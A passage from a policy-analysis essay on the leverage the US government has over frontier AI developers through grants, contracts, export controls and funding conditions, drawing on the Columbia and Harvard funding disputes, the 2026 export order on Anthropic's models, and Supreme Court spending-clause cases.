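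A bigger penalty could reverse the result. If refusing also drove away private customers worth 5% of annual revenue, or $3.4 billion, the developer would do better to accept a delay that cost it half a month's sales. Anthropic warned investors that the president's ban and the Pentagon's designation could cause material revenue losses, and that government actions could damage its reputation with customers, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

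The government has a weaker legal basis for penalties of that kind. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Department of Defense may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms, and challenged only the blacklisting. The department can refuse to buy with little legal risk, but that is the penalty that hurts a frontier developer least.

### What Columbia University paid to recover its grants

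In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled more than $400 million of Columbia University's grants and contracts, accusing it of failing to protect Jewish students from harassment. Columbia settled in July without admitting that it broke the law. It agreed to pay the government $200 million over three years, and another $21 million to settle claims of discrimination against Jewish employees, according to Bloomberg's *Columbia University to Pay $221 Million to End Trump Clash* (2025).

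Columbia paid more than half the value of the cancelled grants, but it had more than those grants to lose. The government had also frozen payments and renewals on other grants and made the university's researchers ineligible for new ones. Columbia University's *Resolution Agreement Frequently Asked Questions* puts the possible loss at billions of dollars. About 80% of Columbia's research grants come from NIH's parent department.

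Under the settlement's non-financial terms, Columbia promised not to consider race or sex in hiring, to keep admissions based on merit, and not to maintain programmes that promote unlawful diversity targets, according to NPR's *What we know about Columbia's $221 million settlement with the Trump administration* (2025). An independent monitor checks its compliance and receives anonymised admissions data, and either side can take a dispute to arbitration. Columbia says that the hiring and admissions terms mostly restate existing law, and that it kept control of whom it hires and admits. If so, the payment and the monitoring were the main new burdens.

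Columbia University also says it didn't sue because it thought a court might restore its current grants but not its eligibility for future ones, and the case would probably have been long. Its future funding was worth far more than the cancelled grants, so winning might have recovered only a small part of what it stood to lose. Within a week of the settlement, the government restored more than half of the terminated grants. Harvard, by contrast, sued over its frozen grants.

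Columbia's settlement is strong evidence that a university will give up a lot to keep federal research money. But Columbia also feared losing its accreditation, its students' federal aid and the visas of thousands of international students, so the settlement doesn't show how much the research money mattered on its own. The government used that money to settle a dispute about discrimination, on terms unrelated to laboratory safety. It could also use money given to an AI developer to make unrelated demands.

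### The export order of June 2026

Ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, the Department of Commerce imposed something close to a mandatory licence on Anthropic. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department sent a private letter requiring the company to get permission before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use.

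Amazon believed it had found a way around those safeguards, according to Gold (2026) in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. But the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

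The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks from the two models and agreed to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for later ones. These promises are vague, but the government got them in 18 days from a company that had refused the Pentagon's terms four months earlier.

The government had more leverage in June. If the two models brought in a tenth of Anthropic's revenue (a guess), losing them for 18 days would have cost about $230 million, more than the whole Pentagon contract. Complying also conflicted less with Anthropic's principles. The Pentagon wanted it to drop limits it cared about, while Commerce wanted stronger safeguards. Anthropic already believed that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair process set by statute.

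OpenAI then delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without an export order, and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best models overnight, which probably made the request harder to refuse.

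### What would be hardest to replace

Export permission is one of several things a developer may need more than federal money. The table ranks them by how much leverage they seem to give government, taking into account how easily a developer could replace them and whether government could lawfully withhold them.

| What the developer needs | Possible substitute | Can government lawfully withhold it? |
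|---|---|---|
| Permission for foreigners to use a model | None, unless it gives up foreign users and staff | Possibly, for national security; the law is unsettled |
| Licences to send advanced chips abroad | Data centres in America | Yes, with wide discretion |
| Advanced chips for use in America | Very few | Mostly indirectly, for example by giving defence orders priority |
| Visas for researchers | Offices in other countries | In individual cases; punishing one company this way would be hard to defend |
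| Power connections and federal permits | Other sites or its own generators | Permits only for reasons the relevant law allows; states and utilities control most connections |
| Security clearances | None | Yes; courts rarely interfere |
| Classified threat information | Its own investigations and private security firms | Yes |

Security clearances rank low, although they would come first on those two tests alone. A developer needs a clearance only for classified work, so the clearance is worth roughly as much as the contracts it makes possible, and those bring in little of the developer's revenue.

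Export licences give government the most leverage. Congress gave the Department of Commerce wide discretion over them and limited the courts' power to review its decisions. But using a model over the internet is different from receiving a shipment of chips, and Ghaffary and Eastland report that the June order raised doubts about whether export controls can regulate access to a model. A court could still take this power away. The government also wants American AI to sell abroad, and a long ban would undermine that goal.

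Chips are harder for an AI developer to replace than almost anything else. Financial Express reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, chiefly at TSMC, and that efforts to build enough elsewhere are at an early stage. But the American government doesn't run TSMC, and it can stop chips from leaving the United States much more easily than it can stop an American company from buying them.

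Another weakness of permits is that Anthropic rents much of its computing, so the permit for a data centre usually belongs to a landlord such as Amazon. Refusing the permit would first hurt Amazon, which doesn't decide how Anthropic tests its models. Local opposition may be a bigger threat. Anthropic warned that changing attitudes to data centres could affect its electricity and water supplies, according to NDTV Profit.

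The government would have trouble carrying out a threat to withhold intelligence about hackers. Without that intelligence, foreign spies could steal a developer's models more easily, and the government wants to prevent that theft as much as the developer does. Developers can also find some threats themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic detected what it said was a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool to try to break into about 30 targets.

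### Whether dependence could grow

Anthropic doesn't depend heavily on any one customer. In the first nine months of 2026, no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue, and the five largest together accounted for about a quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026).

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, and they count the whole federal government as one customer. A developer that got more than 10% of its revenue from the government would lose more by giving up a year of that business than by delaying its sales for a month, since a month's revenue is about 8% of a year's. The disclosed figure could understate a developer's dependence on the government, because agencies also buy AI through cloud companies and other resellers. The company also doesn't have to name the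 customer.

A fall in private investment could also make developers more dependent on government, some more than others. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its public offering, by Mowshowitz's count. OpenAI is in a weaker position, with an operating loss that rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10.9 billion in the third, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The first $11 billion of its latest funding round, which Bloomberg reports it has completed, would cover about three months of losses at that rate, although an operating loss isn't the same as cash spent. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below the company's projections.

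A federal loan guarantee could become worth billions of dollars to OpenAI if investors became less willing to fund it. The warning signs would be fewer months of cash in reserve, higher interest on new debt, a funding round at a lower valuation, or a larger share of new money from governments. OpenAI's revenue grew faster than its losses between the second and third quarters, but its sales rate was no higher at the end of November than two months earlier. A developer short of cash would need federal money more but would be less able to withstand a delay to a model, so only the less expensive safety conditions would clearly become easier to impose.

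The government can also reduce its dependence on any one developer. In June 2026 the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would use a range of suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). That makes a threat to drop any one supplier more believable. But if the Pentagon divides the same work among several developers, each has less to lose by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

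## What the law lets government demand in return for money

Even a developer that badly needed federal money would have some legal protection against the terms attached to it. The Constitution lets Congress spend for the "general Welfare", and the Supreme Court has long allowed it to attach conditions to that spending, including on matters Congress couldn't regulate directly. But since the 1980s the Court has limited what those conditions can require.

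### Three Supreme Court cases

In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold some highway money from any state where people under 21 could buy alcohol. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the condition in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). It required a condition to be clear enough that a state knows what it is agreeing to, and to be related to the purpose of the spending. The drinking age was related to highway money because teenagers were driving to neighbouring states to drink. South Dakota stood to lose only 5% of certain highway grants, which the Court considered mild encouragement.

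Most biosafety conditions would pass this test easily, since safe handling of viruses is plainly related to paying for research on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026), the Court has never struck down a condition for being unrelated to the spending. Clarity could be a bigger problem. If a grant term required only that an AI developer act "responsibly", the developer wouldn't know what it had to do.

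*National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Congress wanted states to cover more people, and a state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid money, which made up more than 10% of most states' revenue. Seven of the nine justices found this coercive. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the expansion was in effect a new programme, and that Congress was forcing states to accept it by threatening money they already relied on. The Court has not struck down any other condition as coercive. A safety condition on new money therefore carries less legal risk than one that puts a state's existing funding at stake.

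The third case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013), was about free speech. Congress had offered billions of dollars to groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad, but only if they adopted a policy "explicitly opposing prostitution". Some American groups wanted to stay neutral because they worked with prostitutes to prevent infections. The Court ruled for them by six votes to two. Congress can decide what its money pays for, so it could forbid groups from using grants to promote prostitution, but it can't use the money to control what they say outside the funded programme. A group that had to declare a belief to get its grant couldn't then express a different one "on its own time and dime".

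Justice Scalia, dissenting, argued that the groups could turn the money down, and that a grant for one activity frees a group's other funds for activities the government opposes. Grants often do free up money this way, but a legal rule based on that would let the government use even a tiny grant to control everything the recipient said. In 1984, the Court had already struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that applied even to a station getting 1% of its budget from the government.

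Government can therefore require a grantee to train its staff in biosafety, but it can't make the grantee endorse the official view of gain-of-function research.

### Which recipients the limits protect

These limits apply to conditions written by Congress and by federal agencies, but they protect states and private recipients differently.

| Limit | State recipient | Private recipient |
|---|---|---|
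| The condition must be clear | Protected | Protected |
| It must be related to the spending | Protected | Probably protected |
| It must not be coercive | Protected | Doubtful |
| It must respect other constitutional rights | The condition can't make the state violate people's rights | The condition can't take away the recipient's own rights, such as free speech |
| An agency needs authority from Congress to impose it | Protected | Protected |

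The rule against coercion comes from the constitutional division of power between the federal government and the states. When private nursing homes argued that they depended on Medicare and Medicaid, a federal district court said that private participation is always voluntary. The appeals court seemed to agree but didn't decide the point. If OpenAI ever needed a federal loan guarantee to survive, it might have less protection from a coercive condition than a state would.

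The need for authority from Congress is a more serious obstacle for agencies. In 2017 the Department of Justice began requiring states and cities that wanted police grants to certify that they followed a federal law on sharing immigration information. Three appeals courts held that Congress hadn't authorised this condition, while a fourth held that it had. In 2025 Congress put the requirement into the legislation funding some of those grants. An agency that wants an unusual AI safety condition could avoid the same dispute by asking Congress to write the condition into its funding legislation.

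In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), the Court held that a prisoner could not recover damages from individual prison officials under a law that applied to their employer as a recipient of federal money, because the officials had never agreed to that liability themselves. A university that breaches a grant condition can lose its funding, but the condition can't make its scientists personally liable without their consent.

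### Whether one grant can bind a whole institution

Grove City College, a private college in Pennsylvania, refused direct federal aid, but some of its students paid their fees with federal grants. The Department of Education asked the college to promise to follow Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in federally funded education. The college refused, although nobody had accused it of discriminating. In *Grove City College v. Bell* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the students' grants counted as aid to the college, but that Title IX covered only the funded "program or activity". That was the college's financial aid programme, so Title IX did not apply to the rest of the college.

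Congress reversed that part of the ruling with the Civil Rights Restoration Act of 1987, which it passed over President Reagan's veto in March 1988. Under the Act, federal aid to any part of a college brings all of the college's operations under Title IX and three other anti-discrimination laws.

The Act is less strict with most companies. It covers a whole company if the aid goes to the company as a whole, or if the company mainly works in a field such as education or health care. Otherwise, if the aid goes to one plant, the Act covers only that plant. If Congress copied this wording into an AI law, a developer with a grant for one data centre might have to follow safety rules only at that data centre.

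Biosafety has no equivalent Act. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2025 that no overarching federal law provides enforceable oversight of laboratory biosafety. NIH wrote the institution-wide rule into its Guidelines and makes it a term of its grants, relying on its general power to fund research. A university could object that Congress never authorized NIH to govern experiments that NIH doesn't fund.

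NIH could reply, with good reason, that the *Grove City* ruling was based on the wording of Title IX, and that the Constitution didn't stop Congress from extending the law to the whole college. Universities also accept the NIH rule knowingly, its terms are clear, and it is related to the spending, at least where laboratories share a building. No court appears to have settled the question, probably because universities have had little reason to challenge rules they can afford to follow.

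NIH's August 2026 draft includes broader penalties that would put a university's unrelated NIH grants at risk. These could be easier to challenge, because some lower courts have objected to conditions that put all funding from an agency at risk, including grants that have little to do with the breach.

### The fight over cancelled grants

In 2025 NIH cancelled hundreds of grants on subjects the Trump administration disfavoured, including racial disparities and transgender issues. A federal judge in Massachusetts set aside the cancellations and the internal guidance behind them. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend the ruling during its appeal.

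In August 2025 the Supreme Court suspended the part of the ruling that covered the cancelled grants, which let the cancellations stand for the time being. Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote, as four justices would have suspended the whole ruling and the other four none of it. She thought the judge could probably rule on the guidance, but that claims over the cancelled grants belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government. NIH had restored many of the grants by the time an appeals court heard the case in January 2026, according to *Federal appeals court hears challenge to Trump administration's NIH funding cuts* (LeMoult, 2026).

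A researcher may now have to sue in one court to overturn a policy and in another to get paid. In September 2026, for example, a judge struck down an Education Department directive that had led it to cancel 104 of 109 teacher-training grants within two weeks. Seven employees had reviewed the grants in about a week, using a directive that didn't define the "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) they were to look for, according to The National Law Review's *Federal Court Strikes Down Mass Termination of Education Grants Tied to DEI* (2026). But the judge didn't restore the money, which the winning states would have to seek in the Court of Federal Claims.

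Recipients have done better when they could show that the government was punishing their speech. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Trump v. Thakur*, which left in place an order blocking some grant cancellations as viewpoint discrimination. Appeals courts in different regions still disagree about the president's authority over grants, according to The Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026).

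Harvard's case involves the most money. In spring 2025 the administration demanded that Harvard change how it was governed, end its diversity programmes and submit to an audit of its students' and staff's viewpoints. Harvard refused, and the government froze more than $2 billion of its funding, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Trump administration appeals ruling in Harvard University case*. In September 2025 Judge Allison Burroughs ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. She found little connection between the cancelled research and the antisemitism the government said it was fighting. Her ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, and Harvard is receiving the money again, according to KSAT's *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (2026).

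The First Circuit heard the government's appeal on 5 October 2026. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026), the government's lawyer told the judges that "there's no First Amendment right to money" and that the cancellations were a contract dispute for the Court of Federal Claims. Nobody has a general right to a grant, but the government still can't withhold one to punish speech. Harvard's lawyer argued that its claims didn't really depend on the contracts. Judge Sandra Lynch complained that the government had announced the cancellations without any investigation. The case still appeared to be undecided in late November.

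Because of the split between courts, a university that lost an NIH grant over a biosafety breach would probably have to seek the money in the Court of Federal Claims, and might lose staff while it waited. The government therefore keeps much of its leverage even when it ends a grant unlawfully.

### Three conditions on an AI supplier

Suppose the government wants to buy an AI model and is considering three conditions.

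The government's legally safest option is to require testing of the model it buys. The testing is part of what the government is paying for, clearly relates to the purchase, and doesn't affect the supplier's other work. Agencies already have broad power to specify what they need, and even the judge who ruled for Anthropic stressed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. An agency would still need to say which tests the model must pass.

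**Testing every model the supplier trains** would do more for safety than testing only those the government buys, because a developer's most dangerous model may be one it hasn't offered to the government. But an agency would have trouble imposing this requirement without Congress. When President Biden required federal contractors' staff to be vaccinated against COVID-19 in 2021, three appeals courts concluded that the procurement law he relied on probably didn't authorise the requirement, though a fourth disagreed. A developer could similarly argue that the law doesn't authorise mandatory testing of models the government never buys.

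Congress would be in a much stronger position. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that cuts off certain federal funds to a university if any part of it denies military recruiters the access other employers get. The Court reasoned that Congress could have directly ordered universities to admit the recruiters, so it could also make admitting them a condition of funding. Congress could probably use its power over interstate commerce to order frontier developers to test their models, and the same reasoning would let it make testing a condition of a contract. The law would have to cover parent companies and affiliates, or a developer could set up a small subsidiary to sell to the government and keep its other models outside the contract.

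**Restricting what the supplier publishes** is the riskiest of the three. A contract can stop a supplier from publishing classified information it receives for the work. But if the government also barred the company from publishing its privately funded research on model weaknesses, it would be controlling speech outside the programme, as it did in the HIV/AIDS case. A narrow ban on instructions for making weapons would have a better chance of being upheld than a ban on criticising the government's AI policy. It is unsettled whether publishing a model's weights counts as speech.

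The restriction might still bind a developer's foreign affiliates, such as a British subsidiary, because they might have less protection than its U.S. offices. In 2020 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the HIV/AIDS groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights, so the government could require them to adopt the policy on prostitution.

### How long executive conditions last

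A president can often impose a funding condition without Congress, and the next president can drop it just as easily. President Trump revoked the January 2025 data-centre order about six months after President Biden signed it, and ordered a replacement for the 2024 pathogen policy the day before that policy was due to take effect. An administration can also use the same grants for unrelated aims, as happened to Harvard and Columbia. The rule that conditions must be related to the spending does little to prevent this, because courts apply it loosely.

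Supporters can fairly answer that the main advantage of executive conditions is speed. NIH relaxed its rules on genetic engineering as the evidence improved, without waiting for Congress, and an agency could tighten a rule just as quickly after a frontier model did something alarming. Congress might take years to respond, and developers could have replaced the model several times by then. An executive condition is also easier to remove than a statute if it turns out to be a mistake.

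The reply is that institutions can't plan around rules that may disappear. Three dozen universities told the court in Harvard's case that even temporary cuts can permanently derail experiments and end young scientists' careers, according to Higher Ed Dive's *3 dozen of Harvard's peers back its court fight*. AI developers would have a similar problem with any condition that required a large investment. Suppose a developer could save $150 million a year by using a federal site, but only after spending $400 million on extra security (invented figures). It would need two years and eight months to break even, so if a new president cancelled the arrangement after two years, it would have lost $100 million. A developer that expected this would decline the arrangement or do as little as the terms allowed.

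Courts have started to limit the most abrupt changes. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for a group of states, holding that agencies can't cancel existing grants solely because of priorities they adopted after awarding them. Agencies can still change their priorities for future grants, and the ruling didn't restore any money, according to The National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026). Ferrarin's *1st Circ. Won't Halt Mass. Ruling Foiling Grant Terminations* (2026) reports that on 3 December an appeals court refused to suspend what appears to be the same ruling. The White House budget office has proposed new grant rules that could change the clause the judge interpreted.

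That protection could also get in the way of safety. If a funded experiment turned out to be far more dangerous than expected, the scientists could argue that the government was applying a new priority to an old grant. An agency could avoid much of this argument by stating in every award that it may suspend work over a newly discovered danger and specifying what evidence it would need.
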